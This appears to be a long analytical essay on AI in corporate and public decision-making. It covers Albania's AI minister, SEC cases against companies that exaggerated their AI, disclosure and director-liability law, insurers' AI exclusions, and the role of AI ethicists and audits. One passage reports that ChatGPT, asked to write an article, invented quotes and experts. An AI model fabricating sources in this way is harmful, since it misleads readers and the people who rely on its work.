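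Procurement is difficult to check because successful corruption stays hidden. According to the Media and Information Agency, Rama points out that 23% of Albanian public contracts in 2025 had only one bidder, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. That is encouraging, but colluding companies can submit several bids for a contract after agreeing who will win it.

Defenders of the reliability argument can reply that nobody knows how often human boards are wrong about closures either, so it is unfair to demand proof only from the system. They can add that parts of the decision are testable. The manufacturer could compare its managers' and the system's past forecasts of orders and closure costs with what happened.

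This reply works for the parts a company can test. For the rest, if nobody knows whether the system or the board is more reliable, the argument gives no reason to replace the board. Shareholders can at least question the directors and vote them out.

### Choices about aims

Part of the decision about the plant is a judgement about what the company owes its workers, and a more accurate forecast would not settle it. Suppose everyone agrees that the customer has a 60% chance of leaving. The expected gain from closure is then about £2.8 million, or £6,900 for each job lost. The company must still decide whether that is enough to justify ending 400 jobs.

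Technical settings can also contain judgments about aims. If the system discounts future savings at 15% a year instead of 8%, the same closure has an expected loss of about £1 million, so whoever chose the rate may have decided the plant's future without realising it. A high rate can be reasonable if the savings are risky, but it also gives the later years very little weight.

One reply is that the law partly settles the aim. British directors must promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to employees, the community and the long term. An AI system might apply this aim more consistently than directors who own shares or have friends at the plant. Raz's account also covers moral reasons, so it allows that a machine could be a better judge of what the company owes its workers.

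I would not rule this out in principle, but nobody could show it with an ordinary track record.

Two directors who disagree about what the company owes its workers will disagree about which past closures were right. British law also requires a director to act in the way she considers, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success. An AI system can forecast the results of each option, but the directors should decide how much weight to give jobs and be ready to defend that decision to the workers who lose theirs.

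### Consent and algocracy

Public power needs a further justification because citizens cannot opt out of their government the way investors can sell their shares. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Knowing best what a country should do does not give someone a right to rule it.

John Danaher, another philosopher, extended this worry to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues, roughly, that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. On his view, governments weaken that legitimacy as they rely more on algorithms that people cannot follow, even if the results improve.

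Danaher distinguishes between collecting people's data secretly and using algorithms whose reasoning people can't follow, and he concentrates on the second problem. He doubts that societies will give up useful algorithms, but he is pessimistic about making them compatible with participation. Expert reviewers, for example, are little help if they can't follow the reasoning either.

The best reply is that people already consent to institutions they don't understand. Few voters could follow a central bank's economic models, but an elected parliament can set the bank's aims and change its powers. An AI system could be legitimate on the same terms if parliament authorised it by law, limited what it could decide and could withdraw it.

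Albanian voters had no chance to consider Diella before the election. Rama's party won in May 2025, and he presented the minister in September, by presidential decree. The court's ruling limits the damage, since Diella has no public power that would need voters' consent.

Parliamentary consent also offers less protection to people whom a system judges individually. A central bank sets one interest rate for everyone, but a procurement system would decide whether a particular company wins a contract. A company that loses needs reasons it can understand and an official who can reverse the result. The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, according to IntelliNews. An audit might expose a rigged score a year later, but the losing bidder needs to challenge the score before the winner starts work.

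## What investors are told about AI decisions

Directors who rely on an AI system answer to shareholders, who seldom see the system or the board's papers and so depend on what the company publishes. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets disclosure rules for listed companies and can act against firms that mislead investors. Its early AI cases were against firms that exaggerated what their systems could do, a practice known as "AI washing".

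### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions (SEC, 2024). Delphia claimed that its AI learned from clients' data to predict which companies would do well, but it had no such system. It paid $225,000. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

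Presto Automation, a Nasdaq-listed company, sold a voice system that took drive-through restaurant orders. It told investors that the system eliminated human order-taking and completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), "intervention" meant only help from restaurant staff. Workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India, entered every order taken by the first version of Presto's own technology. A later version still needed them for about 70% of orders. Before September 2022, every unit Presto installed ran on another company's AI, which Presto described as its own.

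Presto's executives knew about the problem. In January 2023 one of them objected that the company was quoting high accuracy rates to investors when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate. The SEC ordered the company not to break the rules again but, after considering its finances and cooperation, did not fine it.

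Presto hid its human workers, whereas UnitedHealth has stressed that people, not nH Predict, make its coverage decisions. Companies have a reason to exaggerate how much they automate when talking to investors, who hope for lower costs, and how much they rely on human judgement when talking to regulators and customers. Investors can easily check for such exaggeration by comparing what a company tells each audience.

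The most severe case concerns Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app. Its founder, Albert Saniger, allegedly claimed that AI completed over 90% of purchases, according to Holland & Knight (2025). Prosecutors say the real rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that displayed the rate and called the data a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced that he faced one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). The SEC also sued him. There appears to be no verdict yet.

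White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts the charges against Saniger with an earlier SEC settlement with Presto over similar conduct, which was based on negligence and carried no fine. Intent explains part of the difference, since Saniger allegedly lied to investors who asked him directly. But Presto's executives also knew their figures could mislead people. It probably mattered too that Presto cooperated and that the SEC acted against the company rather than an individual.

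### Enforcement and lawsuits since then

In autumn 2026 the SEC pursued outright scams that used the promise of AI to lure investors. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a suit over a platform that allegedly used real financial advisers' names and nonexistent trading signals to take $12.5 million from more than 300 people.

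The SEC is also examining what AI companies tell investors. According to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026), its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that inaccurate statements about important matters could lead to action. He did not name any companies.

Shareholders can also sue, but they usually have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, while the SEC had to show only negligence in its case against Presto. Upstart, which uses AI to assess borrowers, had told investors that its model could adapt as the economy changed. Its share price collapsed in 2022, and shareholders sued. In 2023 a federal judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed claims over vaguer praise of the model. Making a specific, testable claim about AI is therefore legally riskier for a company than calling the technology revolutionary,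 although the specific claim is more useful to investors.

### What counts as material

Whether an American company must tell investors a fact depends partly on whether the fact is material. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. Courts apply the same test to decisions to buy or sell shares. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

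Suppose an insurer with an annual profit of $400 million estimates a 5% chance that a fault in its AI system will cost it $200 million. The expected loss is $10 million, only 2.5% of a year's profit. But the fault would cost half a year's profit, and many investors would want to know about it. The Supreme Court set no numerical threshold, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether the insurer must disclose the risk.

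Bank supervisors use "material" differently, to describe models that need more scrutiny, so a small capital model can be material to them but of no interest to a large bank's shareholders. Presto's voice system brought in very little of the company's revenue, but false statements about it were material because investors were counting on its growth.

Companies do not always have to disclose material facts. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. A company does violate the rule if it knowingly or recklessly tells a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it omits. Unless another rule requires disclosure, a company that never mentions its AI system therefore faces less legal risk than one that advertises the system's speed but omits its errors.

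### The proposal for AI disclosure

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which represents investors' interests to the agency, wants clearer rules. On 4 December 2025 it adopted a recommendation by 14 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025). As Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, companies would have to:

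- define what they mean by "artificial intelligence"
- say how the board oversees AI, if it does
- report how AI affects their internal operations and their customers, where those effects are material

The committee would add these items to Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose, and give companies up to a year to prepare.

The committee cited figures showing that 60% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, see AI as a material risk, 40% disclose something about AI and 15% disclose how the board oversees it. The first two figures probably measure different things, because otherwise at least 100 companies would be failing to disclose a risk they consider material. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s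 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) found AI disclosures in every industry in the index by 2024. The conflicting counts are some evidence for the committee's complaint that companies use the term "AI" inconsistently.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, rejected the idea the same day. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he argued that companies must already disclose AI's material effects on their results, risks and business model, and that the SEC should not write new requirements for every "new thing". Commissioner Hester Peirce doubted that the SEC should "force conformity" when companies use AI so differently. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), but she was about to leave the agency. The SEC has not turned the recommendation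 into a rule.

According to EconoTimes, SEC staff said in June 2024 that they would check whether a company's statements about AI covered its own risks rather than generic ones, and whether it had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects. This guidance created no new obligations.

### An insurer whose AI settles 60% of claims

Suppose a listed American insurer tells investors that AI settles 60% of its claims, or 600,000 of the million it handles each year. If these are mostly for cracked windscreens and lost luggage and average $300 each, they total $180 million. If the other 400,000 average $4,000, they total $1.6 billion. The AI system then settles 60% of claims but only about 10% of the money paid out.

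An investor would next ask what "settles" means. The system might only approve claims, or it might also refuse them. Staff or, as at Presto, a contractor might still check each payment.

The figure also does not show whether the system makes money. Suppose it saves an insurer $15 in staff time per claim, or $9 million a year, but wrongly pays some claims, at $300 each, that staff would have refused. If it wrongly pays 2% of all claims, the mistakes cost $3.6 million and the insurer gains $5.4 million. At 8%, they cost $14.4 million and the insurer loses $5.4 million. The break-even rate is the saving per claim divided by the cost of a mistake, which here is 5%. Wrong refusals are harder to see in the accounts because they look like savings until customers appeal or a regulator steps in.

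No SEC rule names any of the figures an investor would need, but other rules cover some of them:

| Information | What it would tell an investor | Does the insurer have to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, from a random sample of claims | Whether mistakes cancel out the savings | Only if it is material under an existing item, or if the 60% claim would mislead without it |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | Some of the wrong refusals, but none that customers accepted | Generally voluntary, though many health insurers must publish reversal rates for prior authorisation |
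| Complaints | Whether customers are unhappy, and whether this is getting worse | Not usually to investors, but state regulators publish counts for each insurer |
| Human override rate | How often staff disagree with the system | Voluntary, with the same exceptions as the error rate |
| Dependence on one vendor | What would happen if the vendor failed, raised its price or changed the model | Yes, if the risk is material. The insurer must also file any contract on which its business substantially depends |

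Public figures on appeals and complaints combine people's decisions with the AI system's, so an investor can't tell which caused a problem. A low override rate is also hard to interpret, because the system may be excellent or reviewers may be approving its decisions without properly checking them.

Publishing the 60% figure gave the insurer a duty to make sure the figure isn't misleading. If contractors approve most of those claims, failing to mention the contractors would be much like what Presto did. If the system works alone but makes costly mistakes, the case is less clear, because the figure is about how many claims the system settles and not directly about how well it settles them.

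### Should companies have to disclose more?

The strongest argument for new rules is the need for common definitions. One insurer may count a claim as settled by AI even if a person clicks "approve", while another counts only claims that nobody saw. If the first reports 60% and the second 40%, the second may still be more automated. Both figures could be accurate, but a materiality standard alone would not make them comparable. Atkins's objection also applies to only part of the recommendation, because the committee would have companies report AI's effects only when they are material.

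A common definition of AI would soon become dated, and companies would spend money fitting their systems to it. Publishing the value below which a system pays claims automatically would help people who submit false claims. Companies that fear lawsuits tend to respond to new requirements with pages of generic warnings. Atkins (2026) says in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that investors already receive too much immaterial information, and he has ordered a review of the whole regulation.

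Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) discusses two of Atkins's ideas. One is a central list of common risks that companies could refer to instead of repeating. The other is a safe harbor, or protection from liability, for companies that fail to disclose how some widely publicised events affect them. The US Chamber of Commerce supports a safe harbor. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, replied that investors most need to know how each company is exposed to shared risks and what it plans to do about them. This is especially true of AI. Every insurer could warn that AI makes mistakes, but it is far more useful to know that one of them runs 600,000 claims a year through a single vendor's model.

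A modest rule would require any company that publishes a performance figure for its AI to define the figure, say what people still do and give an error rate for the same cases. The rule would add no work for companies that publish no such figures, but it would give some of them another reason to disclose nothing. The SEC could reduce that problem by also requiring every large company to state who on the board oversees AI, which takes a sentence or two.

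### Directors' duty to monitor

Shareholders who think the board ignored a dangerous AI system can sue the directors on the company's behalf. Delaware's main precedent is *In re Caremark* (1996), and the state's Supreme Court restated the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors are liable if they completely failed to set up a system for reporting problems to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored problems reported through it. Shareholders must show bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in *Caremark* wrote that this may be the hardest kind of claim to win in company law.

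A few claims have got past the first stage. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell killed three people. The company's board had no committee or regular process for food safety, and its minutes showed no regular discussion of it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. After a similar ruling about aircraft safety, Boeing's directors settled a claim in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

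Claims handling is about as central to an insurer as food safety is to an ice cream maker. Shareholders would have a plausible case if the system that settles 60% of claims was refusing claims unlawfully and the board had never received a report on it. Their case would be stronger if the board had read a report of unlawful refusals and done nothing. If the system only lost money by paying too many claims, their case would probably fail. Delaware courts have been reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risks, and in 2022 one dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major cyberattack.

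By mid-2026 no final Delaware decision had applied *Caremark* to failures of AI governance, according to Law360's *Operational AI Washing*. Shareholders also need evidence before they sue, and a 2025 change to Delaware law mostly limits what they can obtain to formal documents such as board minutes and presentations. A board that never discusses AI creates few such records, though in *Marchand* what the minutes left out helped the shareholders.

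### How investors vote

Voting against a director is much easier than suing one. Many investment funds take voting advice from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. Glass Lewis, which added AI to its American guidelines for 2025, wants boards to understand and oversee the AI their companies use, but it generally recommends voting against directors only when poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. ISS tends to judge shareholder proposals on such subjects case by case. Under either approach, a board that doesn't oversee AI can expect little opposition from shareholders until something goes wrong.

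The advisers are also losing influence. Glass Lewis has said that in 2027 it will stop issuing a single standard set of voting recommendations. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business said it would stop using outside advisers for American shareholder votes and use an in-house AI tool to help analyse those votes. Its clients could fairly ask how well that tool works.

Shareholders can put their own proposals to a vote. In 2024 a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines won more than a third of the votes. It failed, but companies rarely ignore that much support. Getting proposals to a vote may soon become harder, because in September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed abolishing the federal rule that makes companies put qualifying shareholder proposals on the ballot. State law would then apply, and no state currently requires companies to publish shareholder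 proposals, according to Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

### What insurers refuse to cover

Liability insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so shareholders might learn something from insurers' willingness to cover AI that they don't learn from company statements. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, drafted the exclusions. The broadest one removes cover for all of these harms if they arise from generative AI. It wouldn't apply to harms from a traditional scoring model.

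The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It rules out claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, inadequate oversight of AI, and statements about AI. Under this exclusion, directors facing a claim like the one at Boeing, but over an AI system, could have to pay for their own defence and settlement if the company could not. Shareholders suing over false statements about AI might also have no insurance money to collect.

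These exclusions are optional, and there appears to be no reliable public count of how many policies contain them. AIG, one of the largest commercial insurers, sought regulators' permission to use AI exclusions but said in late 2025 that it had no plans to use them.

An insurer might exclude AI losses even if it thinks a company's model is very reliable, because many companies using the same model could have losses at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from AI. If the losses are independent, an insurer covering all of the companies can expect about 10 losses a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the companies all use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still 10 a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

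Insurance written for one specific system is a better test. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover that pays out if an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. To price this cover for the claims system, Munich Re would have to examine the system's error rate and risk its own money on the result. Shareholders could learn more from that premium than from the 60% figure, but no rule specifically requires the company using the system to publish it.

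## From model validators to ethicists

An insurer that covers an AI system against poor performance wants to know how often the system gets things wrong. It has less reason to ask whether a company should use the system for that kind of decision at all. Some people who follow AI at work expect companies to need AI ethicists, specialists who ask that question and whether the organisation can defend the decision to the people affected.

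### Where the claim comes from

In The New York Times' *A.I. Might Take Your Job*, the journalist Robert Capps (2025) proposed 22 jobs that AI could create. Several are versions of the AI ethicist, who would "build chains of defensible logic" to justify AI decisions to investors, customers and perhaps juries. Capps first asked ChatGPT to write the article, and it invented almost all the quotes and experts. He argued that a magazine pays a writer partly to be responsible for the words, and that nobody can delegate that responsibility to a machine. The economist Robert Seamans told him that companies might one day give their ethics boards much more power. Both men were making predictions, and neither offered figures to show that the change had begun.

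Odile Hounkpatin used to run model validation at the bank Santander and is closer to the work. *AI Governance Redefines Model Risk Management Across Banking* (Hounkpatin, 2026) describes a shift from measuring accuracy to measuring fairness, explainability and impact, with legal and compliance staff joining the validators. She is now a consultant, and consultants benefit when banks think their methods are outdated.

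The demand for defensible decisions also comes from outside finance. In *AI And Drug Development Decisions*, Hayes-Mota urges the boards of drug companies to ask how they would show a regulator or a jury the chain of decisions behind a compound that harmed someone. He wants a named person to sign off on each important AI-assisted decision, but that person could be a scientist or an executive rather than an ethicist.

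### Who does the work now

Companies have mostly given these questions to people who already worked there. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025) draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Privacy teams had primary responsibility for governing AI at 22% of organisations, legal and compliance teams at another 22%, IT teams at 17%, and "ethics and compliance" teams at 6%.

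AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* reports that 67% of respondents in newer IAPP research said that privacy teams had primary responsibility. The IAPP's Ashley Casovan admitted that surveying privacy professionals introduces "a little bias". The bias may be larger than that, so the jump from 22% to 67% is weak evidence of a trend. The IAPP's *When AI governance lands on privacy's desk* reports that 68% of privacy professionals had taken on AI governance work. The bias matters less here because the figure describes privacy professionals themselves.

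Job advertisements suggest the same shift. In 2025, 0.9% of AI-related postings in 22 countries mentioned responsible AI, up from nearly zero in 2019, according to Onrec's *Indeed data shows responsible AI roles are on the rise*. Indeed Hiring Lab counted phrases such as "ethical AI", so the figure includes engineering jobs whose advertisements mention the company's values, but misses privacy lawyers who review AI systems under another title. Demand has also come from outside the technology industry. Lightcast's *Few Employers Ask for “Ethical AI” Skills in Job Postings* found that the health insurer Humana was the top employer for such jobs in early 2023.

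Hounkpatin and Capps are therefore probably right that companies face more questions about fairness and justification, but there is little sign of a new profession replacing validators. Legal requirements are also moving in different directions. European banks will have to assess how credit scoring affects people's fundamental rights, while American federal agencies have stopped asking lenders to justify neutral factors that disadvantage particular groups.

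### An accurate model that charges loyal customers more

Validators can do their job well and still approve a model that treats people badly. The Federal Reserve and other agencies define model risk in financial terms, so a model that makes money by exploiting customers may carry little model risk. Banks usually have separate compliance staff who check for unlawful discrimination, but lawful practices can also be hard to defend ethically.

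Suppose a home insurer has 100,000 customers who have renewed for years. Each costs the insurer an average of £240 a year in claims and expenses. It charges new customers with the same risk £300. A model predicts that 5% of the loyal customers will leave if the insurer charges them £300, and 10% if it charges them £420. At £300, the insurer would keep 95,000 and make £5.7 million. At £420, it would keep 90,000 and make £16.2 million. It chooses £420, and 10.2% leave, almost exactly as the model predicted.

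A validator and an ethicist would ask different things about this model:

| Subject | Validator's questions | Ethicist's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the model predict how many customers leave at each price? | Should someone pay more because she is unlikely to leave? |
| Evidence | How close were the predictions for different ages, regions and price rises? | Who pays the extra £120, and why don't they switch? |
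| Limits | Will the predictions hold if a competitor cuts its prices? | Would customers accept the reason if the insurer told them? |
| Alternatives | Would a simpler model predict as well? | What would it cost to cap the difference or abolish it? |

The validator might record that the model predicted 10% of customers would leave and 10.2% did, and that its errors were similar in all age groups. She might then approve it for renewal prices up to £450 and require a retest in six months. Another validator could repeat the tests and see whether she was right.

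The ethicist's record would have to include an argument. She might find that 70% of customers over 75 pay the higher price, compared with 30% of younger customers, which adds an average of £84 per customer in the older group and £36 in the younger. She might also learn that many older customers don't use comparison websites. The pricing team could reply that anyone is free to switch and that the extra money pays for discounts to new customers. The second claim is false here, because new customers already pay £60 more than they cost. Her record might read: "About 90,000 customers pay £120 extra for the same cover and the same risk. The discount argument fails. I recommend charging them the new-customer price, at a cost of £10.5 million a year." The record should also name the executive who accepted or rejected this advice and give the reason.

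A defender of the bank agencies' definition could say that a validator should consider fines and refunds because they are financial consequences too. But if there is a 10% chance that a regulator will make the insurer refund £50 million, the expected cost is £5 million, less than half of one year's extra profit. An insurer that considered only its own finances would keep the higher price.

British insurers did this. The FCA estimated that 6 million home and motor policyholders were paying high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average for their risk. Since January 2022, the FCA has barred insurers from quoting home and motor policyholders a higher renewal price than an equivalent new customer would pay. An ethicist would have been most useful before that rule existed, since a compliance officer can now enforce it without one.

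New York City went further in November 2026, when its council voted to ban companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same goods or services, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. The ban may not affect insurance premiums, which are mainly a matter for the state.

### Ethics boards at Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an outside council of eight people who could advise it on AI ethics but not make decisions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The dispute was about who should be on the council, so we can't judge from it how good the council's advice would have been.

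Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that did work for a while. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition in the cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members resigned.

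Axon's board could not stop the announcement, but its members could resign publicly. They had reputations and jobs elsewhere, so they risked less than employees who object to a product usually do.

### What ethics staff say about their work

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Co-workers were generally friendly and said they wanted to help. But ethics staff had difficulty when a recommendation might delay a launch, because they generally had no authority to require changes and product managers controlled the time and money.

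Teams also tended to consult them only after the model was trained. Some ethics staff avoided the word "ethics" and presented their concerns as ways to improve the product. This can work when the unfairness is also a product defect, such as a system failing to recognise some customers' accents. It would not have worked on the loyalty pricing model, which was doing what the insurer wanted.

Companies judged their staff by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff struggled to produce comparable numbers. When they gave engineers tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on.

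A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the one who would find a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Staff from marginalised backgrounds often felt this pressure most. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper. She says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

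Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for the study, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually frustrated, although others refused because of confidentiality agreements and could have had worse stories. The study also does not show how ethics staff fare at a bank, where people are used to validators delaying a model. But academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of his company for racial bias in its algorithms, and he said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, because small teams could not audit every product and issues rarely surfaced.

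He had a point about small teams. An ethicist cannot review everything, so the company has to choose what the ethicist reviews. The bank agencies' idea of materiality would help with that choice if it counted harm to customers as well as money.

The IAPP survey suggests that these problems extend well beyond technology firms. In the full report, 61% of respondents named a lack of tangible metrics as an obstacle to reporting on AI governance, and 44% named the lack of a clear mandate. Giving the work to privacy teams may not solve either problem. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) cites Ari Waldman's finding that privacy work in technology companies was often symbolic, and that firms complied with the rules on the surface but did little to protect consumers.

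### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent audit of automated tools that substantially help employers choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor must compare how a tool treats applicants of different sexes and races, the kind of check that ethics staff struggle to get. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

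Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply.

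For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found that only 18 had published audits and 13 had published notices. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

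An employer with a bad result may also save money by not publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. This may be one reason why almost all the published ratios were above 0.8.

Missing data is another problem. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find and concluded that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown sex or race were included. Suppose a tool selected 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 400 applicants did not state their sex. If half of those 400 were men, and the tool selected 120 of these men and 60 of the women, the true selection rates are 54% for men and 39% for women, a ratio of 0.72.

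The city did little to find such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the auditors called the city's helpline about hiring tools, operators misdirected 75% of the calls.

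The city's consumer protection department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It now has a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more staff and a new analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't give auditors a reason to ask whether an employer should be ranking people by, say, a recorded video interview. The law requires a fairness calculation, which a validator could do.

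### Hospital ethics committees

Hospitals have much longer experience with ethical review. Ethics committees spread in American hospitals after 1976, when New Jersey's Supreme Court suggested that one should help decide whether to take Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a coma, off a ventilator. Ellen Fox and her colleagues found that 81% of general hospitals offered ethics consultations by around 2000. But half of these services handled three or fewer cases a year, and only 5% of the people doing the work had completed a fellowship or degree in bioethics.

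Some evidence suggests that the consultations help. Lawrence Schneiderman and his colleagues ran a randomised trial in seven hospitals with 551 intensive care patients whose treatment was in dispute. Among patients who died in hospital, those offered a consultation spent about three fewer days there. Death rates did not differ, and 87% of the doctors, nurses, patients and relatives asked said the consultation had been helpful. Shorter stays are good only if the extra treatment would have been futile or unwanted, but the unchanged death rate makes it less likely that the committees gave up on patients too early.

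Hospital ethicists have an easier job than the insurer's ethicist in several ways. They can talk to the patient or her family before anyone decides. They deal with one case at a time, and doctors have professional duties to the patient that a pricing team doesn't have to its customers. The 90,000 people paying £120 extra probably don't know it, and nobody will ask for an ethics consultation on their behalf.

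Most hospital committees only advise, but committees that review medical research have much more power. Under American federal rules, a university cannot approve a covered study that its review board has rejected. The board must include someone whose main concerns are not scientific and someone with no other tie to the university.

### Four objections to relying on ethicists

Critics rightly point out that ethicists have no agreed standard. A validator can show that 520 borrowers defaulted instead of 400, but two thoughtful people can disagree about loyalty pricing given the same facts. Still, many cases are easier than the philosophy behind them. Kant thought that a policy is unjust if it can succeed only while people don't know about it. The insurer could apply a version of his test by drafting a letter that says, "You pay £120 more because we think you won't leave." If it wouldn't dare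 send the letter, the pricing probably fails the test. A company can also set its own standard in advance, such as a 5% limit on the difference between old and new customers' prices. Compliance staff can then enforce the limit while the ethicist works on cases nobody has thought about.

The staff in Ali's study found that lacking the power to stop a launch is a serious problem. But companies and governments choose how much power to give such staff, and research review boards show that a veto can work. In the policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), Ali and her colleagues argue that regulation could give leaders a reason to prioritise ethics and could protect staff who raise problems. Bank examiners long gave validators similar support.

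A more cynical worry is that ethicists shield managers from blame. The phrase "defensible logic" is ambiguous, since a good lawyer can defend almost anything after the event. Ethan Mollick, a business professor, has called the people who take final responsibility for AI's work "sin eaters", according to The New York Times. An ethicist who writes the justification after the insurer has chosen the price is doing public relations. Dated records would help distinguish this from real review by showing whether she saw the proposal before the decision and whether anything changed as a result. If she has reviewed 200 proposals and altered none, either her role is for show or the company is unusually scrupulous.

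Finally, the people affected never chose the ethicist. They didn't choose the validator either, but her findings are mostly factual, whereas an ethicist who claims to speak for elderly customers may only be giving her own opinion. To reduce this problem, the insurer could show a few hundred customers the proposed price and the reason for it, and the ethicist could include their answers in her report. For disputes that divide the public, elected lawmakers and regulators have a better claim to decide, as the FCA did on renewal prices after a public consultation. This is a good reason to let an ethicist delay a decision and send it to someone more senior, rather than give her the last word on everything.

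### Could an ethicist provide effective challenge?

Effective challenge requires expertise, independence and standing. An ethicist could have all three, but expertise is the hardest to demonstrate.

The ethicist needs enough statistics to see that a fair average can hide an unfair result, enough law to know what the company already owes its customers, and practice at finding the weak step in an argument. These skills don't prove that her moral judgement is good, and later outcomes won't settle that question the way defaults settle a dispute about a credit model. A company can at least test whether its ethicists are consistent by having two of them review the same 50 proposals separately. If each approves 40, they would agree on about 34 by chance. Agreement on 46 would suggest that they are applying a common standard. That standard could still be a bad one, particularly if they had the same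 training, so some reviewers should come from outside.

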